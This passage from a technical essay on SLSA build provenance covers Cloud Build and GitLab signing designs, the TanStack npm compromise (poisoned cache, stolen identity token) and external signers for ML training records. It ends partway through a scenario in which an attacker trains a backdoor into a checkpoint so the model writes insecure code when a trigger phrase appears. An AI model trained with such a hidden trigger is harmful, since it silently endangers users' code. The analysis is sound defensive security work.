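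Since 2023, a build that uses a service account the tenant chose has also been able to obtain identity tokens for that account. A step can use one of these tokens to sign an image through Sigstore. The signature shows that something acting as the account signed the image, but a hostile step could produce it as well as a legitimate one.

### When a build step may request signatures

Binary Authorization is a Google product that blocks containers from being deployed unless a trusted party has signed an attestation for them. Google Cloud's *Create a Binary Authorization attestation in a Cloud Build pipeline* shows how to produce the attestation during a build. The first step builds an image, the second uploads it, and the third calls Cloud KMS to sign the attestation. The signing step requires the tenant to grant the build's service account the role `cloudkms.signerVerifier`.

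Cloud KMS doesn't release the private key, so hostile code in the build cannot copy it. But any step with the service account's credentials can ask Cloud KMS to sign an image, even one that the pipeline never built. An attacker can do this until the credentials expire, and keeps any signatures already obtained. If used for provenance, this arrangement would fail SLSA Level 3, which requires that build steps be unable to use the signing key as well as unable to steal it.

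Two details of the tutorial increase the risk. Its command grants the role for the whole project, so any build that runs under the same account can sign with any signing key in the project. The example also identifies the image by the tag `latest`, so the pipeline may sign the wrong image if another build moves the tag between the second and third steps.

The attestation is still useful against somebody who tries to deploy an image from a laptop, if that person can't start or edit builds. A tenant who needs more protection could grant the role on a single key, to an account that only a separate signing build uses. This would separate building from signing, as GitHub's two jobs do.

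Google also offers an attestation that requires no key from the tenant. Cloud Build signs it automatically after a successful build. Google Cloud describes a deployment policy that uses an attestor called `built-by-cloud-build` to accept only images with this signature. Build steps do not make the signature, but passing the policy shows only that Cloud Build built the image. An image from a hostile build would pass too, so an organisation that cares about the source must also check the provenance.

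### Google's key and GitHub's per-run keys

Anyone who stole Google's provenance key could forge records for any Cloud Build customer whose users rely on that key, but Cloud KMS makes such a theft very unlikely. A key from GitHub's generator is easier to reach because it is in the signing program's memory, but it represents only one workflow and its certificate expires after ten minutes. Mishaev's claim that short-lived certificates leave "nothing to steal" is an exaggeration, because GitHub needs a lasting key to sign identity tokens and Sigstore needs one to issue certificates. A thief with either key could impersonate many projects.

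Google's arrangement is stronger against misuse by build steps, which seems a greater danger than theft. Cloud Build tenants have no setting that gives build steps access to the provenance key, whereas GitHub tenants can let a build job request identity tokens. However, Google's signing service is closed source, while anyone can read the source code of GitHub's generator.

A platform can also misuse a credential that it keeps secret. Until June 2026, Cloud Build fetched stored credentials for some Git hosts without checking whether the person creating the connection was allowed to read them. The service checked only its own permissions, according to the Google Cloud release notes. The flaw did not involve the provenance key, but a signing service with the same flaw could sign for a requester who had no right to a signature.

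Forged signatures are easier to detect on GitHub, at least for public repositories, because they normally have to appear in Sigstore's public log before verifiers accept them. Google's documented procedure involves no such log. A thief with the provenance key could sign a forged record and send it directly to the victim, and slsa-verifier would read it from a file like any other. Google might see unusual requests to Cloud KMS, but it would see nothing if the thief signed offline with a copy of the key.

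Revoking Google's key would be disruptive. Google could stop using it at once, but a verifier with a built-in copy of the public key would keep accepting forgeries until its developers released an update and users installed it. The update would also invalidate genuine records signed with the key. Users could not separate those records from new forgeries by date, because a thief can write any date into a record. A stolen per-run key soon becomes useless without any action, and the log gives each signature an independent date. The project still has to tell users to reject any packages the thief signed while the key still worked.

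The platform can combine the two approaches by signing in its control plane with a new key for each build. GitLab has chosen this design.

### GitLab's move from the runner to the backend

GitLab runs build jobs on machines called runners. Its older provenance comes from the runner itself, and GitLab rates it at only Level 1. In a later decision record, GitLab concluded that signing on the runner could not meet Level 3. nrosandich (2024), in *SLSA Level 3 Provenance Attestations*, planned the change in four phases:

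1. A job in the tenant's pipeline signs the provenance through Sigstore.
2. GitLab's backend, the main web application, generates the provenance.
3. The backend also signs it.
4. GitLab publishes the attestations and adds a verification command to its command-line tool, `glab`.

GitLab's first phase uses a separate signing job, as GitHub's generator does, but the protection is weaker. GitLab puts the identity token in an environment variable, and the job signs a metadata file that the runner wrote. The example job then checks its own signature with a pattern that accepts any signer's identity, so the check can catch a damaged file but not a signature from the wrong signer.

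From the third phase on, the runner has no further role after it uploads the files and reports success. A background process in the backend then writes the provenance and signs it through Sigstore, so the build job never has the identity token. Mishaev advises other platforms to move signing out of the build job before they restrict what builds can download, since otherwise they "harden the wrong boundary".

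GitLab has written the code for all four phases and for a fifth, described in GitLab's *Phase 5*, which adds container images. But in late 2026 the feature is still an experiment, available only behind a feature flag on Ultimate, the most expensive plan. GitLab's *SLSA level 3 provenance attestations* warns that the feature is not ready for production use. Files can be at most 100 MB, which excludes the weights of most large models.

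Public projects on GitLab.com use Sigstore by default. Private projects and customers' own installations use a certificate authority that GitLab creates for each project, with no entry in the public log. `glab` can't yet verify these attestations. For containers, the build job itself reports the digest, which Level 3 allows.

The move protects the signing identity, but it doesn't isolate builds from one another. GitLab's conditions for issuing an attestation cover the project's visibility, the pipeline stage and the feature flag, but not the type of runner. A customer's runner might therefore reuse a machine between builds and still receive an attestation labelled Level 3. The builder ID in the example in GitLab's *SLSA provenance specification* identifies an individual runner, so a verifier can at least accept attestations only from runners it knows are isolated.

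## The May 2026 TanStack attack, in which build code reached the signing identity

On 11 May 2026, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 npm packages from TanStack, a family of open-source JavaScript libraries for web applications. Each malicious version had valid provenance naming TanStack's real repository, release workflow and main branch. TanStack's release job ran the build steps on a machine that could also obtain an identity token, so the attacker did not need to steal a password or a stored key.

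OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), a copy of the official security advisory, lists the compromise as CVE-2026-45321 and rates its severity at 9.6 out of 10. The packages stole cloud, GitHub and SSH credentials from anyone who installed them, then tried to infect other packages the victim maintained. Snyk's *TanStack npm packages compromised* (2026) counted 169 affected packages in this wave, including some from Mistral AI and UiPath. One of the TanStack packages had over 12.7 million downloads a week.

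### From a pull request to the npm registry

TanStack used npm's trusted publishing, in which npm accepts packages from a workflow that presents an identity token. Whoever held TanStack's token could therefore publish packages as well as sign their provenance.

TanStack's *Postmortem: TanStack npm supply-chain compromise* (2026) gives the sequence, with times in UTC:

1. At about 10:49, the attacker opened a pull request, a proposed change to the code. One of TanStack's workflows automatically built such proposals to measure their effect on package size. It ran the outsider's code in the context of the main repository, without waiting for a maintainer's approval.
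2. At 11:29, that run saved a poisoned 1.1 GB cache of dependencies where the release workflow would later look for it. Two minutes later the attacker emptied the pull request and closed it.
3. At 19:15, a maintainer merged an unrelated change, which started the release workflow. The workflow restored the cache, and the attacker's code ran on the release machine.
4. The code took the identity token from the memory of GitHub's job-running program and sent packages straight to npm. The first batch arrived at 19:20:39. A second release run, which another merge had started, produced the next batch at 19:26:14.

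The size-measuring workflow's author had seen the danger and given the job read-only permissions. But GitHub's cache used a separate credential that this setting did not restrict, and runs of this kind shared a cache with the main branch.

### Whether the attack defeated Level 3

On the day of the attack, Kurmi (2026) reported in *TeamPCP's Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back* that the packages had "valid SLSA Build Level 3 provenance attestations". Kurmi works for StepSecurity, which TanStack credits with detecting the compromise. Snyk made the same claim, and VentureBeat and Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages* repeated it. The SLSA project replied that npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2 and that the build platform had broken three of Level 3's isolation rules.

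Before the attack, SLSA's *Bringing improved supply chain security to the Node.js ecosystem* (2023) had already put npm's provenance at Level 2 and announced a separate Level 3 builder for people who wanted a higher level.

The specification also supports SLSA's position on the level. Under its verification procedure, a verifier's list of trusted platforms gives a maximum level for each platform. Kurmi's report reproduces the provenance of one malicious package, which lists GitHub's standard hosted runner as the builder. SLSA's sample list assigns Level 3 to a different signer, the generator's reusable workflow. A verifier that required Level 3 should therefore have rejected the malicious packages. But it would also have rejected TanStack's genuine releases if they came from the same release job, so requiring Level 3 would have helped only if TanStack had changed how it built them.

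The three rules that SLSA cites fit the incident as follows.

| Level 3 rule | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A build must not access the platform's secrets, such as the signing key | Code in the release job took the identity token | Broken |
| A build must not plant false entries in another build's cache | The pull request's build saved dependencies that the release restored | Broken |
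| A build must not influence the environment of a later build | The cache brought hostile code onto the release machine | Broken, but only through the cache |

The third violation adds little to the second. GitHub runs hosted jobs on fresh machines, as the third rule prescribes, and the attacker's code survived only in the cache.

Level 3 requires a build's output to be identical whether or not the build uses the cache. GitHub could object that the release workflow requested the cache, and that Level 3 allows outside influence that a build requests, but the cache rule is stricter than that. A Level 3 platform has to make cache poisoning impossible even when a tenant makes a mistake, as TanStack did with its unsafe workflow.

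Even Level 2 may be too high a rating. According to Sigstore, npm generates provenance in its command-line tool, which a project runs inside its own job rather than in the control plane. Kurmi found that the malware could also write provenance statements and sign them with a certificate obtained through the stolen token, although it could not change the certificate's fields.

The early reports were therefore wrong about the SLSA level but right that valid provenance had not protected anyone. Kurmi also wrote, and SLSA agrees, that provenance confirms which pipeline produced a package, "not whether the pipeline was behaving as intended". How much a real Level 3 platform would have helped is still disputed, and depends on which of its protections were in place.

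### If the build job had held no identity token

Suppose TanStack had built and tested its packages in a job that could not request identity tokens, and a second job had signed and published them, as in GitHub's generator. The attacker's code would have run in the first job and could not have published anything itself.

A separate publishing job that waited for the tests would probably have stopped the 11 May attack, but only by luck. The malware broke TanStack's tests, so the workflow skipped its normal publishing step, and the separate job would not have started either. TanStack lists the broken tests among the things it "got lucky on", and says a more careful attacker could have gone unnoticed for hours longer.

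A careful attacker would have let the tests pass and then changed the package files. The second job would have signed and published the changed package. The attacker would never have had access to the signing identity, and every field of the provenance would have been true, so a user who checked the provenance would still have installed malware.

TanStack's postmortem calls each of the three weaknesses (the unsafe workflow, the shared cache and the exposed token) necessary for the attack. That is right for the attack as it happened, but too strong as a general claim. The postmortem argues that cache poisoning needs a separate way to publish, but the attacker could have used the project's own publishing step. The attacker needed the token only because the malware had stopped that step from running.

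Moving the token would still have limited the damage. The attacker could have tampered only with packages that TanStack was about to release, and only if the tests passed. According to OSV, the last good version of most of the affected packages dated from 15 March, so an attacker who had to wait for genuine releases would probably have infected far fewer than 42 packages in one evening.

Snyk recommends giving token permission only to the job that publishes. But if that job restored the same poisoned cache, the attacker's code could run there and take the token, so VentureBeat adds that the publishing job needs its own clean cache.

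Snyk also recommends that projects tell npm to trust one workflow on one branch instead of a whole repository. This would not have helped TanStack, because the attacker's code was running inside the release workflow on the main branch, and TanStack's postmortem describes npm's trust as already tied to that workflow and branch.

### If caches had been isolated as well

Isolated caches would have stopped the attack, including the careful version, because the release job would not have restored anything that the pull request's build had saved. The attacker's code would have been confined to the size-measuring job, which had read-only access to a public repository. It might have falsified the size measurement, but it could not have altered a release.

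Cache isolation would have stopped this attack even with the token still in the release job. But the token would have remained exposed to any other hostile code in that job, such as a compromised library that TanStack had installed normally. Keeping the token out of the build job and isolating the cache therefore block different routes of attack. GitHub's generator keeps the token out of the tenant's build job, but that job can still restore a shared cache.

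Even with both protections, a compromised library could change the package during the build. SLSA suggests independent rebuilders, who build the same source on their own machines and compare the results. Such a comparison would easily have exposed the TanStack packages. Kurmi compared one of them with an earlier clean version and found that the compressed file had grown from 190 KB to 905 KB and contained 23 extra files. A smaller change would show up only if the build were reproducible, and a rebuilder who installed the same compromised library might reproduce the malicious package.

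### Two failed runs that published packages

Both release runs ended with the status "failure", yet npm received packages during both. SLSA points out that an alert for this combination would have revealed the attack within minutes. Outsiders could have seen this information too, because the provenance that Kurmi reproduces links to the run. But standard SLSA verification tools don't check whether a run succeeded.

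An alert could not have prevented the first batch, which reached npm eight seconds before the first run finished. The second batch came about five and a half minutes after that, so a maintainer or automatic rule that reacted quickly might have cancelled the second run in time.

SLSA also says that an alert could have shortened users' exposure by hours, which seems optimistic. TanStack had no alerts of its own, but an outside researcher reported the packages at about 19:50, roughly half an hour after the first batch. Removing them took longer because npm does not let maintainers withdraw a version that other packages depend on, and TanStack had to ask npm's security team to remove the files. An earlier warning would have saved hours only if npm had also acted faster. And if the malware had not broken the tests, both runs would probably have succeeded, leaving no mismatch to detect.

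### What GitHub and npm had changed by July

On 26 June, GitHub blocked the cache route used in the attack. A run can no longer write to the main branch's cache if an outsider can trigger it and it runs in the main branch's context (GitHub, *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers*, 2026). The change covers the trigger that TanStack's size-measuring workflow used. Affected runs can still read the cache, and if they try to save to it, GitHub logs a warning and the job continues.

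This is narrower than Level 3's rule. Runs triggered by a push to the main branch or by a schedule can still write to the shared cache, so a compromised library that runs in an ordinary test after a push could poison the cache for a later release.

Ose and Steindler (2026), in *Disrupting supply chain attacks on npm and GitHub Actions*, collected this and other recent changes for GitHub in late July. InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026) describes two more that bear on the TanStack attack:

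- GitHub's standard action for downloading source code now refuses, by default, to fetch outsiders' code under the triggers that attackers commonly exploit. A project can opt out. This would probably have blocked the first step of the attack.
- npm's staged publishing holds a new version until a maintainer approves it with a second authentication factor. Projects have to opt in.

Staged publishing makes a stolen identity token less useful, although build steps can still reach the token. The attacker could have uploaded the 84 versions but would then have needed a maintainer to approve releases that nobody had planned. Staged publishing also adds a review of each publication, which TanStack found missing from trusted publishing. It would be weaker against a careful attacker who tampered with a planned release, because the maintainer would be expecting the approval request.

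According to GitHub's guidance, removing long-lived credentials from the pipeline is the most effective single step against credential theft. TanStack's release workflow already published without a long-lived credential, and the attacker used a short-lived token instead. None of the changes InfoQ lists removes the identity token from a job that both builds and publishes, so projects still have to split building and publishing into separate jobs themselves.

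Attackers kept publishing malicious packages with valid provenance after these changes. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reported ten malicious versions of another npm package on 28 August, all with valid provenance.

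## The view that root on the training node is no obstacle

Training code for large models runs on accelerator nodes, the servers that carry the GPUs. It often runs as root, the account with full control of a machine's operating system, so it can read any signing key stored there. On one reading of the SLSA specification this does not matter, because Level 3 requires the platform to keep the key off the machines that run the tenant's steps rather than protect it there. No published source seems to argue this at length for model training, but it follows quite directly from the text of SLSA, and some software build systems already work this way.

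### What the specification already allows

Tenants may change anything in the build environment, and even the weakest attacker SLSA describes, an ordinary project contributor, can run any code in their own builds. Root access adds no capability beyond these. SLSA's sample questions for platform operators cover how they isolate build environments from the control plane, but not whether tenants have root.

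All the nodes of a distributed job count as one build environment, so the signer must be outside all of them, however many there are. In many training programs, a single process gathers the finished weights and writes them to storage. That process shouldn't sign them, even though it may seem convenient, because it runs the tenant's code and is therefore inside the build environment too.

Hosted software builds also commonly run with root. According to GitHub's *Supported runners and hardware resources*, any step on its Linux and macOS virtual machines can become root without a password, and steps on Windows run as an administrator with confirmation prompts turned off. Only GitHub's smallest Linux runner differs, running jobs in an unprivileged container and stopping them after 15 minutes. SLSA's reusable-workflow generator signs Level 3 provenance for builds on the ordinary machines, so root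 in the build job evidently doesn't disqualify a build from Level 3.

GitHub also offers runners with GPUs to organisations on certain plans. A team could train a small model on one of them as root, pass the hash of the weights to the generator's signing job, and get the same kind of provenance as a Python library. Anyone who thinks root rules out Level 3 would have to explain what is wrong with that provenance. But GitHub's runner is a virtual machine, while a training node may be a physical server on the signer's network, and the view assumes that someone with root on the node cannot use it to get into the signer.

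### A training run with an external signer

Suppose the maintainers of good/my-model want to train a 70-billion-parameter model on a shared cluster. The cluster's operator runs a scheduler, which assigns jobs to nodes, and an external signer, which is a signing service on a machine that never runs training jobs. Both are part of the control plane.

1. The maintainers submit a request that names the repository and branch, a container image, the command-line arguments, the datasets and the number of nodes. These are the external parameters.
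2. The scheduler looks up the commit behind the branch and the digests of the container image and datasets. It saves them with the request in a database that the nodes cannot write to.
3. The scheduler prepares clean nodes and starts the job. It gives the job a storage credential that can read those datasets and write to one new directory.
4. The training code runs as root on every node, perhaps for weeks.
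5. The job writes its final weights to the directory and exits. The scheduler saves the exit status and withdraws the credential.
6. The signer reads the weight files from storage and hashes them. It combines the hashes with the scheduler's saved entries and has a key management service sign the result.
7. The signer publishes the record beside the weights.

The nodes never send the signer a message. Hostile training code can put backdoored weights in the directory and get a valid record for them, just as a hostile build can with GitHub's generator. But it cannot change the commit, container digest or dataset digests in the record, or get a record that names another project.

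This depends on the storage credential working for only one job. If a second job could write to the same directory, its weights would appear under good/my-model's name. The scheduler also has to revoke the credential before the signer starts reading. Otherwise a file might change while the signer is reading it, and the record would contain a hash that matches no finished file. That would be a nuisance rather than a forgery, because users would find the mismatch when they compare the hash with the file they download.

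The signer must also treat the weights as plain bytes, because files in some model formats can run code when loaded. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model file for Keras, a machine-learning library, in which an attacker has embedded a layer that executes commands. A signer that loaded the model to inspect it would give the training code a way to run commands in the signer.

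Training jobs can take dozens of arguments, and SLSA advises verifiers to reject any external parameter they don't recognise. It suggests keeping detailed settings in a file in the source repository, so that a verifier only has to check the repository. For a training job, the learning rate and batch size would go in that file, and the job request would only name the file.

A long training run that crashes usually restarts from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the partly trained model. The platform could treat each restart as a new job and list the checkpoint's digest among its inputs, so that a user could trace the records back to the start of training. Researchers may want to log in to a node during a run to fix a problem. Under Level 3, the platform must either record such interventions as external parameters or prevent them.

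*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) lists the facts that a signed record of training should contain. A control plane outside the nodes can supply most of them.

| Fact about the training run | Who can supply it from outside the nodes |
|---|---|
| Dataset names, versions and digests | Scheduler |
| How the job samples the data | Nobody directly, but the scheduler can record the code and settings |
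| Training scripts and commit | Scheduler |
| Container image digest | Scheduler |
| Library versions | Scheduler, unless the job installs others |
| Optimiser, learning rate, batch size and random seeds | Scheduler, if they are in the request or the settings file |
| Accelerator type | Scheduler |
| Driver versions | Scheduler, but only as they were when the job started |
| Start and end times | Scheduler |
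| Checksum of the training logs | Signer, although the job writes the logs |
| Digests of the weights | Signer |

Vandendriessche and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about user code. Their experimental platform, AIBoMGen, lets users upload a model, a dataset and settings, but no programs of their own. They argue that arbitrary code on the worker "would fundamentally undermine the trust guarantees of the platform". This restriction limits the platform to approved classification and regression tasks in the TensorFlow library.

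In AIBoMGen, the worker that trains the model also hashes the files, writes the record and signs it. The platform has to ban user code because code with root on the worker could sign anything. An external signer would remove that risk, but user code could still do things during training that the platform doesn't observe, which is the other reason for the ban.

### What hashing costs

A model with 70 billion parameters at 2 bytes each takes up 140 GB. A signer that hashes 2 GB per second takes 70 seconds to hash it. The signer reads from storage, so the accelerator nodes can start another job while it runs. Even if the whole cluster waited, 70 seconds is less than 0.003% of a 30-day run.

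A speed of 2 GB per second requires a network link of at least 16 gigabits per second and a fairly fast processor. But large models usually come as many separate files, which the signer can hash in parallel. Sigstore lists times of 2.1 and 1.8 seconds, apparently for signing and verifying, for its own model-signing tool on falcon-7b, a 14 GB model. At the slower rate, the 140 GB model would take 21 seconds.

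Other files can be much larger than the final weights. A checkpoint from which training can resume also contains the optimiser's working values. At 14 bytes per parameter, for example, it would be 980 GB and take just over eight minutes to hash at 2 GB per second. A 60 TB dataset would take more than eight hours on one machine. The platform needs to hash a dataset only once, when it enters storage, and can divide the work among many machines. It must then prevent changes to the dataset, or the digest in the record will no longer match what the nodes read.

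Producing the record itself takes little time. Vandendriessche and colleagues measured an average of 0.35 to 0.39 seconds, whether the model trained for 13 seconds or nearly four minutes. They used small models on a single computer, so the result shows only that this time doesn't grow with the length of training.

Level 3 doesn't require the signer to hash the weights, because the tenant may supply the output digest. A platform could save the 70 seconds by accepting a digest from the job. Hashing the stored files is probably still worthwhile, because it catches failed uploads and means the nodes don't need a channel for reporting to the control plane.

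### Tekton Chains

Tekton, an open-source build tool, runs its tasks as containers on Kubernetes, a system for managing containers across a cluster of machines. It already has an add-on, Tekton Chains, that signs from outside the build. Google's *Verifiable Supply Chain Metadata for Tekton* (2021) introduced Chains as an "observer" that can run in a separate trust domain and sign what it captures.

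Chains is a controller, a program that watches Kubernetes for changes. By default it observes every task and pipeline in the cluster, according to Tekton's *Supply Chain Security*. When a run finishes, Chains takes a snapshot of what Kubernetes has stored about it. Tekton's *SLSA Provenance* describes how Chains then converts the snapshot into provenance, signs it with the operator's configured key, and uploads it. The task doesn't call Chains and needs no signing credential. This is close to the training design above, with Tekton and Kubernetes in the scheduler's role.

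However, Chains relies on *results*, short values that the task's own script writes to specially named files, instead of hashing the finished artifact itself. A task that builds a container image writes the image's digest to a result whose name ends in `IMAGE_DIGEST`, and Chains copies the digest into the provenance. Level 3 allows the task to supply this value because it is the output digest.

A task can report its source code in the same way, which is riskier. It writes the repository's address and the commit to results named `CHAINS-GIT_URL` and `CHAINS-GIT_COMMIT`. In Tekton's example, a step called "dummy-clone" prints an address and a commit without fetching anything, and Chains would include both in the signed record. Hostile training code could likewise report any commit of good/my-model as its source.

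Letting a tenant report the commit arguably doesn't violate SLSA Level 3, because Chains puts the commit in the list of dependencies, which SLSA lets tenants fill in. But a verifier that took the source repository from that list could accept a model trained from evil/my-model as one trained from good/my-model, so it needs to check the external parameters instead.

Tekton recommends taking the address and commit from the task that fetched the code. This helps if the training code cannot interfere with that task. Chains can also record where the pipeline's own definition came from, but only if an administrator turns on a Tekton setting. A training platform could avoid the problem by having its scheduler look up the commit, as in step 2 above.

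Tekton also plans to have each task sign its results so that Chains can check them. The signatures would use SPIRE, a system that issues identities to running programs. Tekton calls this support "not yet functional" and so far has implemented only the configuration for connecting to SPIRE. The finished feature would detect changes made to a result after the task ended. It wouldn't catch a false result from the task itself, because the signing program runs alongside the task's steps and would sign whatever they wrote.

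Chains is a separate program, but Kubernetes may place it on a node that also runs build tasks unless an administrator reserves a machine for it. Its signing key is also less protected than the design suggests, because in the setup that Tekton (2025) describes, the key is a Kubernetes secret that any cluster administrator can read. On a cluster where training jobs have root, the operator should at least give Chains its own machine, and preferably also keep the key in a key management service, which Chains supports.

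Tekton also demonstrates a stronger arrangement, in which Chains runs in a trusted execution environment, a processor feature that shields a program's memory from the rest of the machine. A separate service releases the key only after checking what software has loaded there, which is meant to keep the key from administrators. But the demonstration also prints the key file from a shell inside Chains' container, so an operator would have to stop administrators from opening such a shell. Only the signer needs this hardware, so the training nodes could stay as they are.

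### Signing a model and attesting its training

Many projects sign the finished model without attesting to its training. The signature shows that a particular person or organisation approved those exact files, but not how they were made. If a company downloads an open model, renames it and signs it as its own, the signature is valid. To get training provenance as well, the company would have to run a job that outputs the same files. The provenance record would name the repository and commit behind that job, so a reader might discover that the code only copied a model.

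Tools for signing finished models are fairly mature. OpenSSF's model-signing project has published a stable version of its software as a command-line program and a library. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that model hubs such as Hugging Face could use the library to check signatures when somebody uploads a model. The developers also designed the library to integrate with training frameworks such as PyTorch. If the framework signed on the training node, however, hostile training code could use the same identity to sign other models, so a signature made there should not count as Level 3 provenance.

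Google (2023) recommended both signatures and SLSA provenance for machine learning. Sigstore's model-signing repository includes a proof of concept that trains small models on the CIFAR10 image dataset and generates provenance for them on either GitHub Actions or Google Cloud. The Google Cloud version runs the training in Tekton, and Chains signs the provenance. This is the closest thing to a public example of the external-signer design, but its developers left training on accelerators for later.

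The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026) recommends that the producer of a model make signed claims about it. This is weaker than Level 3, which requires the platform to make them. A laboratory that trains models on its own cluster is both producer and platform, so its choice is between a key that the research team can use and one that only the cluster's control plane can use.

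No managed training service or laboratory appears to publish training provenance signed by a machine outside the training nodes. According to Vandendriessche and colleagues, Google Colab, Amazon SageMaker and Kaggle Notebooks generate no cryptographic evidence during training. Tan and colleagues report that developers rarely use cryptography to bind claims about training to the resulting model.

Most discussion of the subject still concerns future work. *S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (Rahman, Acar and colleagues, 2026) summarises a meeting where ten practitioners from eight companies raised signed attestations for individual training steps as a new idea. Many of them were still unsure how to apply SLSA's levels to ordinary software. At OpenSSF's June conference (OpenSSF, 2025), Maruseac invited the audience to imagine asking which datasets a model was trained on. Answering would require combining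 model signatures with SLSA records and other metadata.

Google may be further along internally. Google's *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* describes its approach under the headings of SLSA, artifact integrity and Binary Authorization for Borg, the company's internal system for controlling what software may run. The paper covers model provenance separately from signing. Even if Google signs training records internally, outsiders can't use them to check a model unless Google publishes them.

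The lack of adoption is weak evidence about whether the design would work. A managed training service already has a scheduler outside the customer's job, which needs the container image, arguments and data location to start the job. The service would mainly have to add dataset digests, a hashing step and a signature.

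## The view that a safe key still leaves the training record weak

The objection is that an external signer may keep its key away from training code and still produce a record that is authentic but leaves out most of how the model was trained. In the good/my-model example, the control plane observes the request, the commit and the input digests before the job starts, and the weight files after it ends. In between, code runs as root for weeks on machines that the control plane does not inspect.

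SLSA accepts the premise in its account of the TanStack attack, which explains that a build platform can accurately record what ran within its trust boundary but cannot guarantee that the result is uncompromised: "The boundary of observability is the boundary of the trust context." SLSA mentions two community talks on this limit, *Dirty Dancing* and *From Mild to Wild*.

The remark concerns software builds, but the limit matters more for training. Many software builds take minutes, so nobody has much reason to step in. A training run may last a month, and engineers often want to log in when something goes wrong. A suspicious user can also check a small program by rebuilding it, but few people could afford to retrain a model with 70 billion weights, and nobody can check the weights by reading them.

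How much the record leaves out depends on how the training ran.

| | Declared code runs as root | An engineer opens a shell in the job | A hosted workflow sends training to an outside cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the build meet Level 3? | Yes, if the platform isolates the signer and other jobs from the nodes | Only if the platform records every session as an external parameter | Yes for the workflow, but this doesn't cover the cluster |
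| Source repository and commit | True | True of the code that started the job | True of the workflow that sent the request |
| External parameters | Complete | Incomplete if they omit the session | Complete for the workflow |
| Builder identity | True | True | Names the hosted platform, not the cluster |
| Start and end times | True | True | True of the workflow, perhaps not of the training |
| Output digest | Matches the stored files | Matches the stored files | Matches the files the workflow received |

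### Declared code running as root

If all the training code comes from the recorded commit and container image, root access does little harm to the record, because every field the control plane supplies stays true. If the weights contain a backdoor, an investigator can use the digests to identify exact copies of the code, container image and datasets, and search them for its cause.

The main gap in the record is anything the code downloads while it runs. Level 3 requires only a best-effort list of dependencies, so the code could fetch new instructions from a website every hour and leave no trace in the record. At the summit that Rahman and colleagues summarised, practitioners discussed cutting off a build's outbound network access once it has downloaded its dependencies. Training nodes would still need to reach one another and the storage system, but not the internet. The record also doesn't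 prove that a node loaded the software the scheduler chose. SLSA's *Build Environment track*, still a draft, is meant to let users check more of the platform's layers.

### A shell in the running job

Suppose the training loss, a measure of the model's error, jumps on day 12, and an engineer opens a root shell on one of the nodes or a notebook (a web page for running code interactively) with access to the job. The engineer might use either one to lower the learning rate, skip some data or replace a library. The record would still list the right commit, but that commit would no longer account for the weights.

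SLSA Level 3 prohibits a platform from opening services that allow remote influence unless it records all such interactions as external parameters. Under SLSA, those parameters are complete only if an outside party has no other way to influence the build. A cluster that offers shell access without recording it therefore fails Level 3, however well it protects the key. Because the level applies to the whole platform, even runs in which nobody opened a shell lose their rating.

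In version 1.0 of SLSA's *Threats & mitigations*, the mitigation for an intruder who alters a running build over SSH is that the project's owner must not be able to influence the build process. Version 1.2 keeps that sentence but adds a solution in which the provenance lists the intruder's "access and/or actions". The wording leaves open whether the platform must record what the intruder typed or only that somebody logged in. The isolation rule covers all interactions, which favours the stricter reading.

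SLSA treats the platform's own staff differently. In a second example, on-call engineers can log in to build machines, and users have to decide whether to trust the platform's controls on that access. In a laboratory that trains on its own cluster, the same engineer may be both tenant and administrator. The laboratory could call every researcher an administrator and leave their sessions out of the provenance. That might satisfy the wording of Level 3, but users would have to trust every researcher.

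Training code could also open a notebook itself. The rule applies to services that the platform opens, and Level 3 allows outside influence that the build requested. SignPath, a code-signing company that issues Level 3 provenance for GitHub builds, seems to read the rule this way. It says that GitHub's hosted machines do not allow remote connections unless the build definition specifies them. The external parameters in SignPath's provenance are the repository, the path of the build file, the branch and the commit, so a user would have to read the build file to find out whether it opened a remote session. This reading fits the isolation rule but not the definition of complete parameters, because a notebook is another mechanism for influencing the build.

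### Training on a cluster outside the platform

Suppose a team keeps its code on GitHub but trains its model on a university's cluster. A workflow in good/my-model sends the cluster a training request, fetches the finished weights, hashes them and passes the hash to a separate signing job. That job can then produce valid Level 3 provenance.

SLSA states that its isolation requirement does not prohibit a build from calling a remote execution service or a self-hosted runner outside the platform's trust boundary. Only the hosted platform generates the provenance, so the cluster doesn't have to meet any of SLSA's requirements.

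SLSA requires all build steps to run on a hosted platform, and the build environment includes every machine on which those steps run. The build steps are the commands that the platform runs, so the relevant step in this example is the command that sends the request. The training happens elsewhere as a result of that command, so it is not itself a build step, and the machines that do it are not part of the build environment.

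The record therefore describes the dispatch. It is evidence that a workflow in good/my-model ran at a certain commit and obtained a file with a certain hash. The provenance would look the same if the workflow had downloaded a 140 GB file from a website. The cluster could have used a different commit or different data, or returned a model that someone else had trained.

An unrecorded shell on the platform's own nodes makes the platform lose its Level 3 rating, but the same shell on the university's cluster does not affect GitHub's rating, because GitHub did not open it. A user who looked only at the level would therefore prefer GitHub's record, even though it contains less information about the training.

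The remedy is a second provenance record, which the cluster's own control plane can sign for the training. The workflow can list the weights as a dependency in its own record. The user has to check both records, because a SLSA level does not extend to an artifact's dependencies. Practitioners at the summit that Rahman and colleagues describe considered it essential to know which workload actually ran a build, and only the cluster's record could establish that for the training.

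### What the digest of the weights establishes

Level 3 lets build steps report the output digest because a build could have copied the file anyway, just as a training job could have copied its weights. However, this exception also means that nobody has to check whether training produced the weights. The external signer in the good/my-model design hashes the stored files itself, but the hash shows only that the files were in the directory when the job ended. The signer couldn't distinguish a job that trained for a month from one that sat idle for a month and then downloaded a model.

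If only declared code ran, a reader could usually tell from the repository whether a job had copied its model, because copying a model requires code. Shell access removes that check. The digest still comes from the right job, but a person may have put the file there by hand with commands that appear nowhere in the repository, so the recorded source may not explain the output.

### A swapped checkpoint that passes every check

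Suppose good/my-model trains for 30 days on a cluster that lets project members open root shells and doesn't record the sessions. The user's verifier trusts the cluster at Level 3. An attacker has one member's password.

1. On day 29, the attacker copies the latest checkpoint and trains it further on another machine, so that the model writes insecure code whenever a prompt contains a certain phrase.
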